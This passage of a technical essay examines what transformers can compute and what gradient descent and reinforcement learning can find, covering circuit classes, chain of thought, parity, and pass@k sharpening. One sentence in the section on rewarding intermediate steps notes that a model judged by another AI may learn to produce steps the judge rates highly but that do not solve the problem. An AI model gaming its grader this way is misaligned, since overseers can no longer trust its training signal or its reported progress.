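A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on every position at once, so a longer text gives a forward pass more to do in parallel but no more steps in sequence. Theorists model this kind of computation with circuits made of gates that output 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. The class *TC0* contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed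 power of the input's length and the depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays within a fixed limit.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how theorists proved that a forward pass stays within TC0. They replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit of constant depth. The number of layers is constant, so the combined circuit also has constant depth. Attention needs the majority gates because it averages over the whole text. The proof assumes that each number in the network has about log n bits for a text of n tokens. With a fixed number of bits, the network would be weaker because it couldn't spread its attention evenly over a very long text.

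TC0 includes sorting a list and multiplying or dividing long numbers, so the theorem doesn't rule out a transformer adding two 100-digit numbers in a single pass. In the problems that seem to lie outside TC0, each step needs the result of the step before.

### Following five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and somebody reads out a list of instructions. S means "swap the first two cups", and R means "move the last cup to the front".

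Start: A B C D E
S: B A C D E
R: E B A C D
S: B E A C D
R: D B E A C

The position of cup A after a million instructions depends on the order of the instructions, not only on how many there are of each kind. For example, S followed by R gives E B A C D, while R followed by S gives A E B C D.

Each instruction is one of the 120 permutations of five objects. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes David Barrington's 1986 result that composing a list of such permutations is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class in which circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If constant-depth circuits could follow the cups through lists of any length, they could also solve every other problem in NC1. Constant depth is enough when there are only four cups.

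The same structure appears in tasks people care about more, such as tracking the pieces in a chess game or the variables in a computer program. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extends the result to video by proving that tracking five or more moving objects is at least as hard as the permutation problem.

Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody had proved it by August 2026. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted that month that TC0 might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a proof, published by Anthropic in November, that separates two other classes. That proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, so it doesn't settle whether TC0 is smaller than NC1.

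If the common belief is right, a constant-depth circuit can do little more than guess where the cups are after a long random list of instructions. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) works out the circuit's best strategy, which is to count the instructions that are odd permutations, such as S, and guess among the orders that remain possible. The count rules out half of the 120 orders, so the guess is right one time in 60.

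But this limit concerns networks that must handle lists of any length, and real lists have to fit in a context window. Permutations can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order, so a network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses a tree of this kind. The number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of the list's length, so a million instructions take 20 rounds. If each round took four layers, a network with GPT-3's 96 layers could do 24 rounds, enough for 2^24, or about 17 million, instructions. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a large LLM would fail at this task in practice. For some other tasks, such as working out what an arbitrary computer program will do, nobody knows a shortcut like this, and without one a long enough computation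 needs more layers than the network has.

### What each written token adds

Tracking the cups becomes easy if the model writes down their order after each instruction. Each pass then only has to find the latest order and the next instruction, and look up the result in a table with at most 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. A few layers can do this for as long as the network can keep track of its place in the instructions. But a million instructions now take at least a million passes.

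Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved a much more general result in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). They showed that a transformer can be *Turing complete*, meaning it can imitate every Turing machine, if there is no limit on how much it can write. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Computer scientists generally accept that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm.

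At each step, the transformer writes down the Turing machine's new state, the symbol it put on the tape and the direction it moved. To find out what the machine will read next, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's current place on the tape. It then looks for the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol the machine wrote.

The proof makes the idealised assumptions that each position puts all its attention on the best match and that the network's numbers have unlimited precision. Zaheer and colleagues called the second assumption unrealistic in *Big Bird* (2020).

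Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, needed only about log n bits, where n counts both the input and the written tokens. With so few bits, looking up the tape takes a trick. Attention produces averages, so after i steps the network has the machine's position divided by i. If the machine was at position 3 at step 4 and is there again at step 10, the network has 3/4 in one place and 3/10 in the other, and they don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal put 1/i next to each average, add the negatives of both numbers, and apply layer normalisation, a standard part of a transformer that rescales vectors:

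Step 4: (0.75, 0.25, −0.75, −0.25) → (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22)
Step 10: (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1) → (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22)

Equal positions now give equal vectors, and attention can match them.

Their main theorem covers yes-or-no problems. If CoT(t) is the set of such problems that transformers can solve by writing t tokens before they answer, then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where TIME(t) is the set that Turing machines can solve in about t steps, and the right-hand side leaves out some logarithmic factors. A transformer can therefore do t steps of a Turing machine's work with t tokens, and it can't do vastly more than that. The power it gains depends on how t grows with the length of the input:

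| Tokens written | For a 1,000-token input | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
| Proportional to n² | About 1 million | Also, for example, whether one can get from one point to another through a network of one-way streets |
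| Any fixed power of n | No single limit | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The second row uses a limit from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey that is tighter than Merrill and Sabharwal's own. The last three rows assume a slightly unusual transformer, in which attention is all or nothing, a position can't attend to itself, and normalisation can apply to part of a vector. The upper limits hold without these assumptions.

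Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result about circuits. With T written tokens, a transformer with a constant number of layers can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The numbers in its vectors can have a fixed number of bits, but the length of the vectors has to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose permutations, square numbers repeatedly and evaluate circuits. Chain of thought greatly improved their accuracy, especially when the network had few layers.

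Later proofs are closer to real LLMs. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves Turing completeness for softmax attention, the kind that LLMs use, provided the network has information about how far apart two tokens are. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the number of bits in the attention weights grows only as log log t for a computation of t steps. For a trillion steps, log₂(log₂ 10^12) is about 5.3, which is a realistic number of bits even after multiplying by a modest constant.

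### More steps without more text

A network can also get more steps by running the same layers several times before it writes a token. In a *looped* or *recurrent-depth* transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back in as its input. *Looped World Models* (2026) credits Giannou and colleagues with a 2023 proof that such networks can run arbitrary programs. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) summarises later results, one of which is that the number of loops needed for problems like the cups grows only as the logarithm of the list's length. A million instructions would take roughly 20 loops, or a small multiple of that, instead of a million tokens.

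Loops also avoid a bottleneck in ordinary LLMs. There, a layer can use what earlier layers computed at previous positions, but a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. A loop sends back a whole vector, and a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers has room for 64,000 bits. But a written token, unlike a loop, gives the model an extra position to use as memory, so a looped transformer can imitate chain of thought only if it has spare positions.

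Developers have built looped language models, though not very large ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of LLM theory, describes a family called Ouro with up to 2.6 billion weights, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. These models still learn to predict text by gradient descent. A modest change to the design should therefore satisfy critics who object only to the fixed number of layers, but those who want a different learning algorithm need some other argument for it.

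### A universal computer made from Gemini

The theorems so far are about transformers with specially chosen weights. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed that a model already on the market could simulate any Turing machine without retraining.

They used a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. It has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If the string is A B C D and the rule for A B is "write A", the next string is B C D A. The system keeps reading from the front of the string and writing to the end, and the string can do the job of a Turing machine's tape.

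An LLM can play the same role if software shows it two symbols at a time and adds its output to the end of the string. Schuurmans and colleagues started from a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two tape symbols. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine when its tape contains a description of that machine. They converted it into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols, and wrote a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that contained all the rules. They switched off the randomness in the model's output and tested it on every rule, and it got all 2,027 right. This check is enough as long as the same prompt always produces the same output, because the computation consists only of applying these rules.

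*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857, and Meta's Llama 4 followed them all. Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. They trained only a codebook, which translates the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the network and translates its outputs back. Above a certain size, the random networks also followed every rule. The researchers conclude that training makes a language model's power to compute easier to use, because people can then program the model in ordinary language, but doesn't create that power.

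A critic of LLMs could instead conclude that universality is no evidence that a system is intelligent or close to it, because a random network and even a table can be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a 4-gram model, a table of which symbols tend to appear together in runs of four, can imitate any Turing machine in this way.

The method is also extremely slow. Each symbol in the string can react only to the symbol on its right, so passing a marker to the left is easy, but passing it to the right takes a series of signals that travel all the way round. With n symbols in the string, moving one place along the tape takes

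Left: 2n steps
Right: n(n − 1)² + 3n steps

For 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 calls to the model, and a move to the right takes 980,400.

### What it would cost to run the missing algorithm

Byrnes thinks a gaming card could run an AGI. If any computer could, then an LLM with an unlimited scratchpad could too, given the right prompt. So LLMs can in principle represent the algorithm behind general intelligence, unless intelligence involves something that no computer can do.

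That doesn't make it practical. Byrnes estimated that the brain needs at most 10^14 operations per second. If an LLM had to write one token for each operation, and it wrote 100 tokens a second, then simulating one second of thought would take up to

10^14 / 100 = 10^12 seconds ≈ 32,000 years

Carrying out only one elementary step per token would also waste nearly all of the model's computation. A network that uses a trillion weights does about two trillion operations to produce each token. To be useful, an LLM has to do much more than one elementary step of thinking in each pass, and the universality proofs don't show that it can.

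An LLM with a code interpreter can avoid this overhead by writing the algorithm as a program for an ordinary computer. But it has to know what program to write, which again raises the question of whether LLMs can discover the missing algorithm.

The other gap is between weights that exist and weights that training finds. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) comes closest to bridging it. Malach proves that very simple next-token predictors, which are linear and easy to train, can approximate any function that a Turing machine can compute, provided their training examples include the intermediate steps. He calls the number of intermediate tokens the *length complexity* of a task, and shows that a learner can sometimes need less data or computation if the examples spell out more steps.

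This helps with long division, because textbooks contain worked examples. It helps much less with the algorithm Byrnes has in mind, because people can't write down what their cortex is doing. Reinforcement learning might discover the steps without examples, but Malach's theorem doesn't cover that. Even for parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s), which is well inside TC0, suitable weights are much easier to construct by hand than to find by training.

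The essay *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* treats the practical question as how a model uses its capacity. A system can store a separate procedure for each kind of task, which takes more room as the world's variety increases, or it can store a general way of learning, which takes a fixed amount of room. With unlimited resources, the two would behave the same. The essay suggests that LLMs may rely too heavily on storage, and learn too little, to become general with a feasible amount of resources.

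### Memory and mistakes

A real scratchpad is finite. If a context window holds a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, its text can store at most

10^6 × log₂(10^5) ≈ 1.7 × 10^7 bits ≈ 2 megabytes

In the older proofs, the whole history of the computation had to fit in the context window, so a billion steps needed a window of about a billion tokens. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that the window only has to grow with the amount of memory the algorithm uses. A program that runs for a billion steps but never stores more than a thousand symbols would need a window of a few thousand tokens. A model can also save text in files and read it back later, though whether such notes can carry new understanding as well as data is a separate question.

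*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) concludes, more pessimistically, that no single transformer with finite precision can do even simple arithmetic on inputs of every length. The two results use different models of the transformer, so both can be correct. The pessimistic result matters little in practice, because every real input has a limited length and every real computer also has limited memory.

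Mistakes are a more serious problem. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, it gets n steps right with probability

P = (1 − ε)^n

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To have an even chance of finishing n steps without an error, the model needs an error rate of about 0.69/n per step. For the 980,400 steps that move Schuurmans's machine one place to the right, that is about one error in 1.4 million steps. LeCun used a version of this formula in 2023 to argue that models that write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers.

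The formula is right, but its assumptions are too gloomy. Suppose the model does each step three times and takes the majority answer. At an error rate of 0.1%, two of the three attempts go wrong about 3 times in a million, so the chance of getting through 10,000 steps rises from 0.005% to

(1 − 3 × 10^−6)^10,000 ≈ 97%

for three times the work. This depends on the errors being independent, and a model that misunderstands a rule will get it wrong all three times. Checking the result in a different way can catch some of those errors as well.

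LLMs must already be correcting themselves on a large scale. The OpenAI model that solved a Millennium Prize problem worked for 88 hours. If it wrote a single chain of thought at 50 tokens a second, it wrote about 16 million tokens. If every token mattered and it couldn't correct mistakes, it would have needed an error rate below one in 23 million tokens to have an even chance of succeeding. Much more likely, the model made many mistakes and noticed them. Mistakes are easier to notice in mathematics than in most work, because a wrong step often leads to a contradiction. Somebody running a business might not find out for a year that an early decision was a mistake.

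## Which algorithms training can find

Next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning can't find every algorithm, even though a transformer with a scratchpad can carry out any of them. For some procedures, gradient descent gets almost no signal until the network has nearly all of the procedure in place. Others earn a reward so rarely that training never finds them. Training works well for procedures it can build in small steps, each of which slightly improves the loss or the reward.

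Requiring training to find literally any algorithm is also too strict. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that if secure encryption is possible, no efficient method can learn every function that a computer can quickly compute. A secure cipher with a secret key, for example, is quick to compute but can't be learned efficiently from examples. People can't learn it that way either, and an AGI only has to find the algorithms that a brain can find.

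### Parity, easy to compute and hard to learn

Parity is theorists' favourite example of the gap between computing a function and learning it. In the usual version, somebody secretly picks some of the d positions in a string of bits. The learner sees example strings, each labelled "odd" or "even" according to the number of 1s in the secret positions, and has to label new strings. If the secret positions are the first, second and fourth, the string 1 0 1 1 is even, because it has two 1s in those positions.

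A small network can compute this. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) describe one with a single hidden layer that has one more unit than there are secret positions. The network adds up the bits at those positions, and the hidden units turn the total into even or odd.

Gradient descent struggles to find these weights because finding only some of the positions that matter doesn't improve the network's guesses. Suppose a network has learned that the first and second positions matter but has missed that the fourth does too. The fourth bit is 1 half of the time and flips the answer when it is, so the network's guesses are no better than chance. The same is true of a network that has found 49 positions out of 50. The loss barely falls until the network has found them all, so gradient descent has almost no signal to follow.

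Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient would change if the secret set were a different one. For a network with weights w, they proved that

Var(gradient) ≤ G(w)² / 2^d

where the variance is across all possible secret sets, and G(w) limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion. The gradient is therefore almost the same whatever the secret is, and tiny errors can drown out the difference. The bound applies to every architecture, so a bigger network is no solution. In their experiment, a network with one hidden layer learned parities of short strings, but at around 30 bits it did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

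Other methods can learn parity easily. If 1100 is even and 0100 is odd, the first position must be in the secret set, because only that position changed. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, combines examples in this way and needs only about as many examples as there are bits. It can therefore learn from a few dozen examples what gradient descent can't learn from millions. This is a simple example of what Byrnes claims about intelligence in general, though it doesn't show that intelligence is like parity.

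Parity can be hard to learn even when nothing about the task is secret. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that an LSTM, which reads one bit at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits in a string. But Shoshani and Shamir proved that an ordinary network with one hidden layer and random starting weights needs exponentially many steps to learn the same task. With the constants in their proof, failure in a run of a million steps is guaranteed only for strings of about 250 bits or more, although in practice people see failures on much shorter strings.

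### What intermediate steps change

An LSTM can keep a running answer as it reads, and a transformer can do the same by writing the answer down:

Bits: 1, 0, 1, 1
Running answer: odd, odd, even, odd

Each running answer depends only on the previous one and the next bit. A string of 50 bits has more than 10^15 possible secret sets, but the 50 bits and 50 running answers make fewer than 5,000 pairs of tokens. A learner that sees the running answers can therefore do a small search at each step instead of one search through all the possible sets.

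Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update when training supplies the correct result of every intermediate step. The steps combine the secret bits two at a time in a tree, so eight bits give four results, then two, then one. The transformer can also learn quickly from steps it generates itself, as long as extra data lets it check whether they make sense. But Kim and Suzuki built the rule for combining two bits into the network, so it only had to learn which positions to combine.

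### Amplifying a rare demonstration

Training data rarely spell out every step. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when only a few examples do. They trained small transformers from scratch to compute the parity of all the bits in a string. Each training example was either long, with the running parity written out after each bit, or short, with only the final answer, and the probability of a long example was p.

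They first trained the model with next-token prediction alone, on 12.8 million examples (50,000 steps of 256 each). When three-quarters of the examples were long, the model soon answered perfectly. When only a quarter were long, and the software always chose the most probable token, the model did no better than guessing on strings of 50 bits. The switch between these two results happened when about a third of the examples were long (p = 1/3).

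The threshold follows from what the model can and can't learn. It soon learns to produce long answers correctly. It doesn't learn to produce correct short ones, because it would have to compute the whole parity at once, so its short answers are guesses. The first token of a long answer is simply the first bit of the string, and a guess matches that bit half of the time. With p = 0.25:

First token matches the first bit: 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.625
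The answer then continues: 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4
The answer then stops: 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6

After copying the first bit, the model continues into a long answer with probability 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of long answers in its training data. When p is below 1/3, this probability is less than one half, so the most probable output is to copy the first bit and stop, which is right half of the time. The weights still contain a procedure that computes parity perfectly, but the model uses it only when the software samples tokens at random and happens to start a long answer. More training on next-token prediction doesn't change this, because the model already matches the proportions in its data.

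Reinforcement learning does change it. Suppose the model writes 1,000 answers. About 250 are long and correct, 375 are short and correct by luck, and 375 are short and wrong. If the software keeps only the correct ones and trains on those, the share of long answers rises from 25% to 250/625, or 40%, which is already past the threshold. Each further round doubles the odds of a long answer:

p_(n+1) = 2p_n / (1 + p_n)

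The share rises from 5% to 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and 45.7% in successive rounds. Even if it started at one in a million, it would pass one third in only 19 rounds. Learning the long format in the first place would be harder, because at that starting share only about 13 of 12.8 million examples would be long.

In the experiments with p = 0.25, reinforcement learning took the model from guessing to 100% accuracy after very few additional examples, and its answers grew from one token to 50. Three reinforcement learning methods worked, though one was unstable with some settings. With p = 0.05, starting reinforcement learning after 20,000 steps of prediction was unreliable, and waiting until 50,000 steps made success more likely. On strings of 11 or 12 bits, prediction alone sometimes eventually succeeded, but its disadvantage seemed to grow exponentially with the length of the string.

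Tsilivis and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler model, a series of linear predictors that take products of pairs of tokens as inputs. The model first learns by next-token prediction, with a penalty on large weights, and then repeatedly samples answers and trains on the correct ones. The theorem assumes that the checker verifies every step of a long answer, not only the result, and that the share of long examples, p, does not shrink exponentially with the string length, d. For instance, p can be 1/d² but not 1/2^d. Under these conditions, the total number of training steps grows only as a fixed power of d, and the number of reinforcement learning rounds grows as log((1 − p) / p).

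Tsilivis and colleagues found similar behaviour on harder tasks. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 learned to multiply five-digit numbers from 808,000 examples, a quarter of which showed the working. It got almost nothing right before reinforcement learning, then improved rapidly. With seven-digit numbers and working in only a tenth of the examples, all three runs failed because the models had not learned the working from prediction, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B was trained on school maths problems, 5% of which had worked solutions. Reinforcement learning soon brought it level with a model trained on worked solutions to every problem. It then surpassed that model, and its answers no longer resembled the examples. The researchers suspect that these later gains drew on its original pretraining.

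This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model succeed where prediction alone would need an unreasonable amount of data. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can find new algorithms, because the training data included the procedure for parity from the start. The training data has no worked examples of the algorithm Byrnes has in mind, so reinforcement learning would have none to amplify.

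### When almost every attempt fails

A model might still reach a new procedure by putting together steps that it already takes now and then. Suppose a solution needs six unusual steps in a row, and the model takes each with probability 0.1:

0.1^6 = 0.000001

Only one attempt in a million succeeds. A batch of 16,000 attempts would contain a success about 1.6% of the time, and the other batches would teach the model nothing. In GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, the software makes several attempts at each problem and scores attempt i by

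A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are over all the attempts at that problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, and there is no difference to learn from.

If each step has a probability of 0.7 instead, the result is very different:

0.7^6 ≈ 0.118

About 12% of attempts succeed, and a group of 16 attempts has an 87% chance of including at least one success. A sevenfold improvement in each step makes success 118,000 times more common. A modest improvement in the base model can therefore turn reinforcement learning from useless to effective, so a failure with today's base model is weak evidence that the next one will fail. This calculation underestimates the chance of success for problems with many different solutions, since a thousand separate routes of this kind would raise it from one in a million to about one in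 a thousand.

Rewarding intermediate steps also restores the signal. If the software can check each step, the model needs about ten attempts to get the first one right. Once it has mastered that, it needs about ten more for the second, and so on, for a total of around 60 instead of a million. A single check halfway would also help, because the model gets three steps right once in a thousand attempts. Kim and Suzuki cite experiments by Lightman and colleagues in which LLMs that got feedback on each step did significantly better at hard reasoning tasks than those that got feedback only on the result.

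The difficulty is recognising a good step. This is easy in arithmetic, but nobody could tell whether a model is three steps into discovering a better learning algorithm. Developers can ask another AI to judge the steps, but the model may then learn to produce steps that the judge rates highly but that don't help solve the problem.

### Starting with easier problems

Developers can sometimes avoid judging steps by including problems that need fewer of them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model gets a starting point and a shuffled list of arrows that form two separate chains, and has to name the end of the chain that the point is on. Training rewards only the final answer and never shows the model how to follow a chain. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed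 number of layers can solve the task in one pass for chains of every length.

They proved two results about a simplified one-layer transformer. If some fixed share of the training problems start near the end of a chain, the model learns to follow the arrows one at a time, and the training time grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. The model can then solve problems that start much farther from the end. The proof also requires the other training problems to be very long, though the experiments worked without this restriction. But if every training problem starts far from the end, the model hardly changes even after exponentially long training. At first it sometimes jumps between chains, so from far away it is about equally likely to finish on either one, and slightly improving its steps makes almost no difference to where it ends up.

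The proof assumes that the model already steps forward somewhat more often than backward. Reinforcement learning then turns this weak tendency into a reliable procedure.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. They tested it on problems at difficulty 15:

| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
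|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| An even mix of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| An even mix of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model in the last row was never trained on problems as hard as the test, yet it did far better than the model trained only on problems that hard. Training only on very easy problems also failed. In a version where the relevant variables formed a single chain, 98 of the 100 correct solutions the researchers examined traced the chain backwards and then worked out the values in order.

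This supports the commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who hoped that reinforcement learning could rediscover the core of intelligence. It is better evidence than the parity experiments, because nobody demonstrated the procedure during this training. But Qwen had presumably seen a lot of algebra in pretraining, and the easy problems used the same procedure as the hard ones. If a better way of learning helps only once most of its parts are in place, as Byrnes expects, there may be no easy problems on which having just one part earns a reward.

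### How little one attempt can teach

Even when attempts succeed, each may teach the model very little. Toby Ord estimated how little in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model gets something to learn from every token. A token carries at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 once the model is good at predicting text. When a checker only passes or fails an attempt, the whole attempt provides at most

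H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

bits, where s is the model's success rate. This comes to 1 bit if the model succeeds half of the time, 0.52 bits at the 12% in the example above, and 0.00002 bits at one in a million.

Ord notes that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote more than 10,000 tokens for some problems, and guesses that long software tasks take about a million:

Pretraining: about 3 bits per token
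An attempt of 10,000 tokens: at most 0.0001 bits per token
An attempt of a million tokens: at most 0.000001 bits per token

The gap will widen as developers train models on longer projects. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says of month-long projects that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

Reinforcement learning has nevertheless worked very well, and Ord's best guess is that it works by teaching narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another. Ord therefore expects LLMs to keep improving at whatever developers train them on, but to gain fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs. That would be a serious problem for anyone relying on reinforcement learning to produce general intelligence.

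Ord also gives reasons why the estimate may matter less than it seems to. It is an upper limit on what a model could learn, and neither method necessarily gets close to its limit. Partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are also more useful than others, since knowing whether a plan worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

The parity experiments suggest another reply, that pretraining supplies procedures and reinforcement learning selects among them. Choosing among procedures that a model already has takes very little information, because 20 bits are enough to pick one out of a million.

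Building a new algorithm from rewards alone would take more information. Ord estimates that GPT-4 trained on about 10^13 tokens. If a developer generated that many tokens in attempts of a million tokens each, the 10 million attempts could provide at most one bit each, or 1.25 megabytes in total. One of Byrnes's commenters put the genome's instructions for the brain at about a megabyte, so this limit doesn't rule out finding an algorithm of that size. But to reach the limit, the model would have to succeed at half of its attempts and learn something new from every one.

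### Rewarding thought during pretraining

Han and colleagues proposed using rewards from the beginning, on artificial tasks with few symbols. Other researchers have applied reinforcement learning to ordinary text. In 2025, a group at Microsoft had a model think before predicting the next token and rewarded it if the prediction matched. A group at Nvidia rewarded a thought according to how much it helped, which in simplified form is

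R = ln π(x_t | x_<t, c) − ln π(x_t | x_<t)

where c is the thought and x_t is the token that comes next. In Sutskever's detective novel, suppose the model gives the murderer's name a probability of 1/3 without thinking and 0.95 after working through the clues. The reward is then −0.05 + 1.10 = 1.05. Unlike the tiny improvement in average loss from ordinary prediction, this reward goes directly to the thought that solved the case.

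The text itself contains the right answer, so developers don't need a separate checker and can train on almost any document. A thought also gets some reward even if it raises the probability of the right answer only a little. This could make reinforcement learning less narrow than Ord fears. But writing a thought of several hundred tokens to predict a single one takes several hundred times as much computation, so doing this for every token would be expensive. Both groups also started from pretrained models, and the method can only reinforce useful thoughts that a model already sometimes has.

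### Gradient descent that can learn anything

Each of these obstacles applies only to some forms of gradient descent. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that gradient descent can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity, if the network starts with the right weights.

They designed a network that works like a computer. Some of its weights serve as memory, each storing a bit in its sign. Another part does the computing, using units whose output stays flat over the range of inputs they receive. The gradient there is zero, so training never changes that part. Control units determine which memory weights the gradient can reach, and when the network gives a wrong answer, the update flips the signs of exactly those weights.

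The network can write to its memory only when it makes a mistake, so it answers at random while learning, which lets it record something from about half of the examples. To learn the parity of 50 bits, it stores up to 50 labelled strings, which take 50 × 51 = 2,550 bits of memory, and then runs Gaussian elimination on them.

In this set-up, gradient descent updates the memory of a learning algorithm that someone has already wired into the network, rather than discovering one. The starting weights don't depend on which function the network has to learn, and a single design can cover everything learnable within a given limit on time and examples. But random starting weights would almost never contain such an algorithm. Shoshani and Shamir call the set-up "contrived", and they prove that gradient descent can do badly from an ordinary random start.

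The construction also depends on batch size, because Abbe and Sandon's network learns from one example at a time, and averaging over a large batch obscures the details of individual examples. Abbe and colleagues showed that if the software rounds gradients to multiples of ρ, a suitably designed network can still learn anything that is efficiently learnable with batches smaller than 1/(8ρ). With batches much larger than log(n)/ρ², where n is the number of input bits, it can do no better than a method that uses only approximate averages over the data, and no such method can efficiently learn parity. For ρ = 1/256, the first limit is 32 examples and the second is 65,536 × log(n). LLM developers use batches of millions of tokens and low-precision arithmetic, so their training is probably closer to the second case, although real chips don't round exactly as the theorem assumes.

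Anyone who could write such starting weights for a general intelligence would already have the algorithm that Byrnes is looking for, so the universality proof doesn't help find it. The proof does rule out a blanket argument that gradient descent is too weak to produce general intelligence, because anyone making that argument has to specify which starting weights, data and precision they assume.

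## Whether reinforcement learning has taught models algorithms they lacked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has made LLMs much better at mathematics and programming. A higher score doesn't show that a model has learned a new procedure, because it may already have had the procedure but rarely used it. To find out, researchers give the model from before this training many more attempts.

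### One attempt and 256 attempts

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a base model that is right 1% of the time:

pass@1 = 1%
pass@256 = 1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 92%

Suppose reinforcement learning raises this model's success rate on single attempts to 80%. That makes the model useful in practice, but the base model could already solve the problem occasionally, and training only made it do so more often. Researchers call this *sharpening*.

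Sharpening can also have a cost. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one of them 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never:

| Attempts at each problem | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better at first, but the base model overtakes it at the 14th attempt. When this happens, training has made the model more reliable on some problems and worse at others.

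Failing in k attempts can't prove that a model lacks an ability, however large k is. An LLM gives every possible token some probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce a correct proof by chance, as random typing would. In practice, a model lacks a procedure if it never uses that procedure successfully in as many attempts as it is feasible to run.

### The case for sharpening

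The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights each with a version trained with RLVR. The tests ranged from school problems to AIME 2024, a hard American competition.

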